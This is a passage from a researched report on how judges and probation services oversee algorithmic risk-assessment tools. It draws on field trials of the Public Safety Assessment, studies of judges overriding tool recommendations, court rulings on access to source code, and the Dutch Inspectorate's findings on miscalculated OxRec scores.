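In Utah, the same tool moved judges' decisions in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges make the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. Judges there were harsher than the tool's recommendations. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, they set cash bail when the tool would have recommended release. With the PSA, that figure fell to 46.1%, and the share of people released without cash bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%.

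Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the harms. The more harmful one considers cash bail, the more clearly the data show that judges decide better with the PSA. With other weights, the result is ambiguous or suggests that they decide better without it. Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score gives judges only half of what they need to know, because it predicts what a person will do if released but not whether bail would change that. Two people with a 40% risk of a new arrest get the same score, although bail might prevent one person's arrest and have no effect on the other's, or even cause it. To estimate such differences, the researchers had to assume that their data included everything that influenced the judges. This is more plausible when judges decide from paper files than when they decide in a courtroom.

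Two trials in Iowa ended early. Polk County began withholding the PSA from a random half of cases in January 2018, and Linn County began withholding it from a random half of people in July. The design called for two years of cases and two more of follow-up. In May, Republican legislators voted to end the programme at once. The governor vetoed the bill but decided that the pilot would stop on 31 December (Iowa Public Radio, *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short*, 2018). That December, *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) reported no credible evidence of an effect in either direction, because too few cases had finished and those that finish within months tend to involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records. No later results from either county seem to have appeared.

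An official who helped run the Polk County programme told Iowa Public Radio that more people were going home before trial and that violent crime had not jumped. Griffin and colleagues explain that such before-and-after impressions are unreliable because governments often introduce a tool together with other reforms, and the population and the economy change too. Dane County, for example, had shortened the wait for a first hearing ten months before it introduced the PSA. Published successes can also be unreliable. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, once promoted encouraging results from Lucas County, Ohio, but later added a note that the research behind them could not be reproduced.

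Most of the literature is of this weaker, observational kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. For example, if 40% of people were jailed without a tool, about 30% would be jailed with one, and a reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%. Those gains would be worthwhile, but they may not be real, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

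### Whom judges make exceptions for

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff produced a recommendation to divert the person from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

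Overall, the same share of nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison as before, and there was no robust fall in reoffending. The judges also appeared to rely on the scores less over the years, which suggests that they didn't find the scores very useful.

Age explains much of the result. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the tool, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by four percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have counted this kind of leniency as bad prediction, and so overestimated the potential gains from using such tools.

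Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from the tool's advice. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate one. In the courts that responded most to the tool, disparities grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly at any given score. An override rate alone doesn't show these differences, so a court has to compare how often, and in which direction, its judges depart from the advice for people of different groups with the same score.

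### Judges who override well

Angelova and colleagues measured whether judges help or harm when they override a tool's recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

Some of these judges may have preferred to release more people than the tool's designers did. To separate preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 85% the algorithm ranked as safest. The judge had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this from the records of other judges who released almost all their defendants,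 and whose defendants were similar because cases were assigned nearly at random.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance when they overrode the tool. The 10% of judges who overrode it successfully did so about as often as the rest and had similar experience and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less successful judges became more likely to jail low-risk people.

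The estimates can be used to estimate the share of judges who do better than the algorithm, but they are too imprecise to reliably identify which judges those are. A court therefore could not use them to let only the better judges override the tool.

Differences between the tools may explain why these results also seem to contradict those from Dane County, where following the tool in every case would have made things worse. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, and it predicted nearly as well as a complex machine-learning model. The PSA uses the same scoring everywhere and sorted people by risk poorly in Dane County. How much judges should defer to a tool depends on how well it works in their court.

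### Too much trust or too little

Lawyers often worry about automation bias, but judges may instead routinely disregard the tool, in which case the court has bought something that changes nothing. Agreement rates alone are not enough to distinguish these problems. In the Dane County cases with a printout, judges agreed with the tool 75.5% of the time, but most of that agreement would have occurred without the printout, so the 75.5% figure does not show automation bias.

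The evidence suggests that American bail and sentencing judges disregard advice from these tools more than they over-rely on it. They often override it, and in Virginia they relied on the tool less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of this research found no sign of general over-reliance. Laboratory studies are consistent with this. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In another by Green and Chen, advice made people more accurate, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

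Judges follow advice more when it protects them from blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Advice can also protect judges who make lenient decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In Virginia, a second tool, for sex offenders, could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score shielded judges from blame if the person reoffended.

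Employees have less freedom than judges to disagree with a tool. Probation staff in the Netherlands, for example, have come under pressure to follow a tool's score. Findings about independent judges are therefore weak evidence about officials whose managers monitor when they depart from a tool's advice. The findings may also not apply to language models, because a draft judgment from a language model supplies reasons and wording as well as a recommendation.

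Both problems can occur in one court. In Dane County, the judge disregarded many recommendations, but for about 13 in every 100 people with a new-crime score of 5, the printout led the judge to require cash bail instead of a signature bond. The trial found no reduction in crime to justify this change.

### Does a human check make a tool safe?

Many laws and policies allow governments to use a decision tool provided that a person can overrule it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. The condition protects people only if the overseer can recognise the tool's mistakes, and Green argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot. The requirement then does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and lets an agency adopt software it could not otherwise justify. If something goes wrong,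 blame falls on the official who failed to intervene instead of on those who built and chose the tool.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all, produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

The field studies support much of this. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges made things worse when they intervened, and it took a careful study to show it. But Dane County contradicts the stronger claim that human oversight does not correct tools, because the judge's freedom to disagree there spared people a good deal of needless cash bail. A legislator who had read only the mid-Atlantic results might have made the tool's recommendations binding and done harm.

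Another reply is that correcting predictions is only one reason to keep a human in charge. Virginia's judges were lenient with young offenders because they considered them less culpable, and a more accurate tool would not change that. Those who interpret the right to a fair hearing as a right to a human judge would want one even where the software predicts better. This is a good argument for human judgment, but an agency that relies on it still has to show that the tool's advice doesn't make the judge's decisions worse.

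Green's proposal still holds despite these objections because it requires evidence about each arrangement. That evidence would have supported different rules in Wisconsin and in the mid-Atlantic city.

### Checking a draft instead of advising on the result

A tool can also help after the judge has reached a view. Insight, the Social Security tool, flags possible faults in a draft disability decision but does not recommend granting or refusing benefits. It might flag a draft in which the judge finds that the claimant cannot stand for long but then suggests a job that involves standing all day.

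A tool that flags inconsistencies in a draft is easier to oversee than a risk score, because the judge can check each flag against the draft and an auditor can do the same later. A risk score predicts a future event, so the judge cannot check it when deciding. An auditor would have to wait two years to see whether the prediction came true or, if the person was jailed, guess how they would have behaved if released.

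Automation bias may also lead a judge to treat a draft without flags as correct, although the software checks only for faults on its list. A draft can be consistent and properly cited and still misjudge the medical evidence. False alarms create the opposite problem, since a judge who has dismissed 20 useless flags may dismiss the next one unread. An agency therefore needs to know how many flags were right, how many of those led to a correction, and how many errors the software missed. To estimate the number of missed errors, reviewers have to read a random sample of unflagged drafts without using the software.

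If fewer appeals succeeded after courts introduced a checker, that would be encouraging but weak evidence that it helps, for the same reasons that apply to bail reform. Careful judges may also be the first to use the checker, which could make it look more effective than it is. Using it on a randomly chosen half of drafts would avoid both problems.

### How to test a human check

A court that wants to know whether its judges improve on a tool must have its record-keeping in place before the first case. For each decision, it should log the version of the tool, the inputs, the score, the recommendation, the judge's final decision and a short reason for any override. Having the judge enter a provisional decision before seeing the advice also helps, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a judge who agreed with the tool was persuaded by it. But writing down a view first may make the judge less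 willing to change it, so the court should use this step in a sample of cases and compare them with the rest.

Once the outcomes are known, the court needs to score the overrides. Counting the releases that went wrong is not enough, because that count leaves out everyone the judge jailed against the tool's advice. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, a statistician can use the method of Angelova and colleagues to compare each group of judges with the tool at the same release rate. The court can also compare outcomes by the reason for the override and tell its judges if, for example, overrides for untreated addiction usually turn out well and those for an out-of-state address do not.

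None of this shows whether the court would be better off without the tool. To find out, the court has to randomly select some cases to go ahead without it. Dane County did this using only the last digit of the case number. The court should choose the outcomes and the length of follow-up in advance, and decide how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one missed hearing or one crime. Utah's results show that the conclusion about the tool can depend on that choice.

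A court planning a trial should also work out how many cases it needs. With a new-crime rate of 27%, about 1,200 cases in each group are enough to detect a fall of five percentage points reliably, but detecting a fall of two points requires nearly 8,000 in each group. A small court could not collect that many in a reasonable time and would have to pool its cases with those of other courts that use the same tool in the same way. The court would also need a commitment from whoever controls the programme to let the trial finish, which the researchers in Iowa did not have.

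## Obtaining the code, data and test results from the builder

A court can make the comparisons described so far using only the tool's scores and its own case records. These comparisons do not show why one defendant got a high score or whether a programmer mistyped a number. To find out, an overseer needs material that often only the builder has, and the builder may refuse to hand it over.

### What to ask for

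| Item | What an overseer can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Compare the tool's purpose, inputs and predicted outcome with the legal test | Whether the program matches its description |
| Formula or weights | Recalculate a score, if the model is simple | Whether the inputs were correct |
| Source code | Look for differences between the design and the program | What the model learned, if the weights are in a separate file |
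| Training data | See whose records the builder used and who is missing | Which patterns the model took from them |
| Validation results | See how accurate the tool was, and for whom | Whether it is as accurate in this court |
| Logs | Establish which version ran in a case, with which inputs | Whether the score was right |
| Permission to run test cases | See how the output responds to a change | What happens in cases nobody tried |

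A builder can easily refuse a vague request. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, lists what one defendant's lawyers requested from the builder of a DNA program. They asked for the code for the exact version used in his case, including any components written by other companies. They also asked for bug reports, records of changes, and every crash, false positive and false negative from the validation studies. Such records show where a program has already failed, but builders seldom volunteer them.

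### Why running the tool can reveal more than reading it

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. In a tool with a trained model, much of it may be generic code that reads the inputs, multiplies each by a weight stored in another file and adds up the results. The same code could produce sensible or absurd scores, depending on the weights in that file.

An overseer who can run the tool enters an invented defendant, notes the result, changes one input and runs it again. Suppose that adding one past missed hearing raises the predicted risk of missing a future hearing from 20% to 25%. The odds have risen by a third, from 0.25 (1 to 4) to 0.33 (1 to 3). If the tool is a plain logistic regression, as documented, one more past missed hearing must raise every defendant's odds by a third. A defendant at 50% should therefore move to about 57%. If that defendant moves to 70% instead,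 the program is doing something undocumented.

A logistic regression model with 12 inputs has 13 unknown numbers, the 12 weights and a constant. If the tool shows exact probabilities, 13 well-chosen runs are enough to calculate the weights and constant. It takes many more runs if the tool shows only "high" or "low". A competitor could use the same method to copy the formula, which is one reason builders restrict testing.

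Test runs also show how the installed version handles unusual or incomplete input. If a clerk leaves the age field blank, for example, the tool might reject the form, or it might read the age as zero and return a score anyway.

But nobody can test every combination of inputs, since just twenty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two experts on software testing who filed a brief in Pickett's case, warned that correct results on some DNA samples do not rule out wrong results on others. Their example was FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. Its code contained an undisclosed function that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A tester who did not know about the function might never have chosen the inputs that exposed it. An overseer should therefore ask for both the code and permission to run it.

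### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Texas

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a risk score from a tool called COMPAS. Nobody in the courtroom could recalculate the score, because the tool's builder, then called Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the secret score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check that the court was sentencing him on accurate information.

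The court disagreed. Loomis had the same report as the judge, with 21 questions and answers about matters such as earlier arrests. He could correct any mistakes in them and argue that other facts made the score misleading. But this only let him find errors in the inputs. If Northpointe had given one answer ten times the weight it deserved, Loomis could not have found out. The two sides could not even agree on how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis believed it counted as a risk factor, while the state maintained that the tool only compared him with other men.

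The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also carry these warnings:

- The builder has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
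- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its builder developed it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

A judge learns from these warnings that information is missing, but not how far to discount the defendant's score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had earlier refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

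*Loomis* is also weaker support for secret scores than it may appear. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it little or no weight. A defendant whose sentence depended on a secret score would have a stronger claim.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered a school district's use of software to rate teachers. The software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and the district could dismiss teachers with low scores. The builder, SAS, kept the calculation secret even from the district. The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct them. Recalculating one teacher's score meant paying for the whole analysis again, and could change every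 other teacher's score.

Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and he allowed their due-process claim to go to trial. He made no final ruling that the district had broken the law, and the parties settled before trial. He also did not order SAS to disclose anything, reasoning that if a secret calculation makes a fair procedure impossible, the agency should give up the policy and the company can keep its secret. This deals with the trade-secret objection, but the teachers never find out whether their old scores were right.

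### Source code in New Jersey and Spain

Loomis could not rely on the rules for scientific evidence because they do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, though they do apply when prosecutors want a jury to hear the output of new software. Prosecutors charged Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Analysts could not interpret the DNA traces on the guns with ordinary methods, so prosecutors turned to TrueAllele, a program built by Cybergenetics. It estimates how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to a sample than if a stranger did.

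Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at the code under supervision and video surveillance, taking notes only by hand. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. He was arguing that the defence did not need the code, but the appeal judges took his estimate as evidence that reading the code without running it would not be a meaningful review.

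They held that a defendant may have the code and development records of such software, under a protective order, after showing a particular need for them. To decide whether the defendant has shown that need, a judge considers:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the builder's intellectual property
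- anything else peculiar to the case

The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. None had examined whether the code correctly carried out the method. Upturn, a group that works on fairness in technology, pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all of the studies. Eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by those rulings, because the courts had relied largely on the same studies, on Perlin's testimony and on each other's rulings.

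The judges also cited errors that outsiders had found in other programs, including FST and TrueAllele's competitor STRmix. The makers of STRmix (2021) replied that the briefs submitted to the court contained some incorrect statements about their program. Cybergenetics reported in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) that prosecutors had asked the court to reconsider, arguing that its opinion relied on incorrect information. The judges acknowledged that errors in one program do not show that another has them. Still, the errors found in other programs show that validation studies and years of use can fail to reveal mistakes.

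In Spain, electricity suppliers use BOSCO, a program that applies written rules, to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. In 2018 the foundation Civio asked the responsible ministry for the program's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, and the ministry handed over a functional description and a set of test cases. Civio argued that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require, and that only the code would show whether there were other errors.

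Two lower courts rejected the request. They accepted that copyright protected the code and that attackers could use it to reach databases with tax records and information about disability and domestic violence. Civio called intellectual property an excuse in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025). Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, overturned their decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ruled that Civio should have the code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. When software decides who receives a social benefit, checking that it follows the law may require access to its code.

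The court weighed the interests in this particular case, so its ruling does not open all government software. The government had developed BOSCO itself, so no private company stood to lose a trade secret. But Civio did not have to be a rejected applicant or show that the program had harmed it, whereas Pickett could ask for code only because prosecutors were using its output against him.

### The builders' objections

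Builders argue that their code is valuable because competitors do not have it. Perlin told the court that at least ten other groups had developed software similar to TrueAllele. If every criminal case could expose the code to competitors, companies might invest less in such tools.

A protective order meets much of this concern. It lets named people use confidential material for one case and allows the court to punish them if they reveal it. Pickett's lawyers proposed that Cybergenetics provide the code on a stand-alone computer, where their expert could run the necessary software and copy relevant lines for a report. Their proposal barred anyone with an interest in a competing product from seeing the code. A federal court in northern California, which hears some of the world's most expensive patent disputes, has a model order that lets reviewers print parts of the code and sets no automatic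 financial penalty. If competing technology companies can litigate under those terms, a murder defendant should not face stricter ones. However, the expert's findings may stay under seal, so the next defendant has to repeat the review.

A court can also appoint its own expert, which helps defendants who cannot pay for one. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's supreme court ordered an independent review of a breath-testing device's code, and the reviewers found significant errors. However, a neutral expert may not look for the weakness that matters to a particular defendant. The judges in *Pickett* thought someone working on the defendant's behalf should do the evaluation.

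Showing the material only to the judge best protects the secret, but it helps the defendant least, because defendants cannot answer evidence they have not seen. This undermines equality of arms. Abrahamson's account of *Loomis* also suggests that a judge may not know what to look for.

The security objection to releasing code is strongest for a program such as BOSCO, which connects to live databases. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from reporting weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The authority can remove passwords and connection details, and let reviewers run a copy that has no access to real records.

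Finally, builders warn that people will game a tool if they know how it works. A defendant might lie in an interview about using drugs or having friends with criminal records. But defendants can't change their past arrests, and COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history, according to Northpointe's own guide. The builder can ask for the interview questions to stay confidential without keeping the whole formula secret.

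### Explaining a case and explaining a design

*Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) distinguishes explaining the outcome of a case to the person affected from explaining the tool's design to the public and oversight bodies. A defendant wants to know which facts raised the score and whether they are correct. An oversight body might ask why the builder trained the tool to predict arrests for any crime when judges are worried about serious crimes. The answer is of little use to the defendant and isn't contained in any single case file.

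Strandburg argues that builders can explain most of a tool's design even when nobody can follow the model's calculation. They can state what the tool assesses, which outcome it predicts, which inputs it uses and how officials should combine its output with other facts. She would not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold any of this where the law requires an agency to explain its rules. She would also put summaries of the training data and the validation results on the record. The training data themselves should usually stay private, and some technical settings could remain confidential too.

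Agencies often buy tools under confidentiality agreements that prevent them from giving such explanations. Strandburg recommends that agencies refuse confidentiality terms covering information about training data and validation. A court has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so the contract should guarantee access to the items in the table above, including test runs.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. EU data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the credit-scoring company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every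 step is enough. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with a slightly higher income.

If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically rule out access because a trade secret is involved. This ruling would not have helped Civio, which needed the code to look for errors affecting thousands of people, and the phone customer would have gained little from a copy of the code.

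The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, although the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. It may not apply when a judge genuinely weighs a score against other evidence, and criminal courts come under separate data-protection rules.

Market surveillance authorities enforce the EU AI Act in each country. For high-risk AI systems, they can demand full access to the builder's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires it, including remote access through a software connection. To obtain source code, they must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have already exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

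Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can also obtain documentation they need for their work. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. None of these powers may interfere with judges acting in their judicial role, and none gives a defendant access to the regulator's file. The Act's separate right to an explanation covers the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but not the code or data.

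### What access cannot give

A defence lawyer who has the weights of a short points-based score can redo the calculation in minutes. The written formula may still differ from the one in the software, or may itself contain errors, as the published formula for the reoffending tool OxRec did.

An overseer can have all of a complex model's files and still miss a dangerous rule in it. Strandburg describes researchers who trained two models on the same hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. One was a neural network, whose layers of calculations are too intricate for a person to follow, and it performed very well in validation. The other was less accurate but readable, and it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Pneumonia is more dangerous for patients with asthma, so a hospital that followed the model might have sent high-risk patients home. Patients with asthma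 had done well in the records because the hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care.

The data scientists and doctors could have foreseen this, but they noticed it only when they read the simpler model. The neural network had presumably learned the same false lesson from the same data. It might also have learned others that did not appear in the simpler model, and the researchers had no way to tell, even though they had all the code, data and weights. Several companies publish the weights of their language models, but a judge cannot look through billions of numbers to find out why a summary omitted a witness.

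Strandburg thinks some models that people cannot read may be useful enough to justify the risk, so she does not conclude that agencies should ban them all. But people are better at finding a rule's blind spots when they can read it, and validation does not fully make up for losing that ability. Whether greater accuracy is worth that loss is a value judgment, which she would leave to those who set the system's goals, including the public, rather than to the builder.

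## Checking that the tool computes correctly and fits the people it scores

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a person is to commit another offence. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it and published the formula with all its weights, so anyone could inspect it without a court order. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service began using it in 2018 to help them advise prosecutors and judges. Their software miscalculated the scores from the start, and nobody noticed for seven years.

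The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found the errors in 2025 and published them in February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, probation staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year. They enter 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex, drug use and earlier violent convictions. OxRec gives the risk of reoffending within one and two years, for any offence (general reoffending) and for violent offences. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% is "low", 30% to 50% is "medium" and above 50% is "high".

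### Three faults in the software

The Inspectorate compared the program's source code, design documents and history of changes with the published research. It found three faults, all present since 2018:

- The program used the formula for detained people on people who were not detained, and vice versa. Risks came out too high for people who were not detained and too low for those who were.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people got the formula for detained people, which was the right one for them.
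- In the general reoffending score, the weight for drug use was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so drug users' risks came out too low.

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, give the Dutch formulas. OxRec adds up the weights for a person's answers to get a total, $T$, and converts it into a risk, $p$:

$$p = 1 - S^{\exp(k\,(T - 0.039))}$$

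$S$ sets the general level of risk, and $k$ sets how strongly the total affects it. For general reoffending within two years, $S$ is 0.4450 and $k$ is 0.8604 for detained people, while $S$ is 0.5612 and $k$ is 0.7741 for everyone else. The 0.039 makes up for an input that the Dutch version leaves out.

A hypothetical prisoner uses drugs, has spent a year in detention, and has other weights that add up to −0.68. With the correct drug weight, the prisoner's total is −0.109.

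| Calculation | Two-year risk | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 51% | High |
| Wrong drug weight only | 49% | Medium |
| Wrong formula only | 40% | Medium |
| Both faults | 39% | Medium |

The swap causes most of the errors. For totals between about −0.14 and 0.27, the swap alone changes "high" to "medium" for people detained for six months or more, and "medium" to "high" for people who are not detained.

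The six-month fault did no harm as long as the formulas were swapped. But if a programmer corrected the swap and not the six-month fault, people with short detentions, who made up 76% of the Dutch prisoners Fazel and colleagues studied, would start getting the wrong formula. A repair therefore needs testing just as the original program does.

### What the 21% counts

The Inspectorate estimated the effect of the errors with a computer simulation. For each of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs, it calculated the risk once as the published studies prescribe and once as the probation service's software did, then compared the resulting labels.

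| Label from the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The label for general reoffending was therefore wrong for about 21% of the combinations. The software's underestimates of this risk were off by 4.9 percentage points on average and its overestimates by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because the formulas for the two groups are more alike.

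The 21% is a share of possible input combinations, not of real people. The simulation gives rare and common combinations equal weight. Half of the combinations describe women, who were only 6% of the prisoners in the Dutch study. Three of the four detention-length categories cover six months or longer, but only about 22% of those prisoners had been detained that long.

The swap would have raised the risks of the 6,329 people in the Dutch study who were not detained and lowered those of the 1,962 prisoners detained for six months or more. If the people scored since 2018 were a similar mix, the swap made many more scores too high than too low.

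In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), an exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, Struijs asked how many serious violent offenders had got out early because of the faults. Van Bruggen, the state secretary, replied that nobody can establish whether the faults changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct a staff member's judgment afterwards. That is true of the advice, but if the service kept the inputs, it can still put each past case through the correct formula and count how many people got the wrong label. The Inspectorate suggested retraining OxRec on data collected since 2018, so at least some of the records should exist.

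### Why nobody noticed

Probation staff saw the percentage and the label but not the weights, so they could not check the calculation. A wrong score of 39% looks as plausible as a correct one of 51%. Staff also often never learn whether someone reoffended. The Inspectorate found too few software tests and no regular validation. No single person or body was responsible for the tool.

Even regular validation could have missed the swap. Both formulas give a higher risk for a higher total, so the wrong formula ranks people who are not detained in the same order as the right one, and the AUC for that group would not change.

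An overall calibration check could also have missed the swapped formulas. Suppose the service scores 100 people who are not detained and have a 28% risk, and 100 long-term prisoners with a 44% risk. These were the average rates of general reoffending for people on probation and for prisoners in the Dutch study. The swapped formulas give everyone in both groups a score of 35%. If 72 of the 200 people reoffend, or 36%, the tool looks almost perfectly calibrated. Only checking each group separately shows that it overestimates the risk by seven percentage points for people who are not detained and underestimates it by nine for prisoners.

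Counting the labels might also have raised suspicion. Fazel and colleagues found that very few people outside prison had a risk of general reoffending above 50%, so if staff were seeing many "high" labels in this group, something was probably wrong.

The most direct check is to run the tool on invented people and compare each score with a hand calculation from the published formula. Fewer than 40 invented people are enough to test every type of answer in both formulas, and the first long-term prisoner among them would have exposed the swap. The hand calculation needs to use the weights from the published research, because weights copied from the program could put the same mistake in both calculations.

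### A Swedish formula for Dutch defendants

Correcting the software does not make the formula suitable for the people it scores. Fazel, Chang and colleagues derived OxRec's weights from the records of 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009 (*The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, 2016). They warned that the tool would probably be less accurate for prison populations that differed more from Sweden's. Dutch probation staff also use it for people who have never been in prison, including suspects who have not been convicted.

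Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked its builders to validate it in the Netherlands. Fazel and colleagues used data from 2011 and 2012 on 9,072 Dutch prisoners and 6,329 people on probation. Within two years, 44% of the prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59% in Sweden, so the original formula predicted far too much reoffending. The researchers recalibrated it by choosing new values of $S$ and $k$ for each group but kept the Swedish weights.

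Recalibration corrects the level of risk but not the ranking within a group, because each person's total score stays the same. The Inspectorate reports that the AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands, but the Swedish figure is for violent reoffending within one year and the Dutch figure is for two years. Over two years in both countries, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The Dutch result is not unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools in which the larger studies found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75.

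The builders and the Inspectorate disagree about whether recalibration was enough. Fazel and colleagues thought it was, because the predicted and actual numbers of reoffenders then matched, and because they wanted to test an existing tool rather than build a new one. The Inspectorate argues that the service should have had the weights re-estimated on Dutch data, because each weight depends on the other inputs and on how the builder defined them. Fazel and colleagues accept that recalibration is insufficient if the inputs have very different effects in the new population, but they did not re-estimate the weights, so their study does not show whether this was true of the Dutch prisoners. They had enough data to re-estimate them under the rule of thumb they cite, which is ten outcomes per input, since nearly 4,000 of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended.

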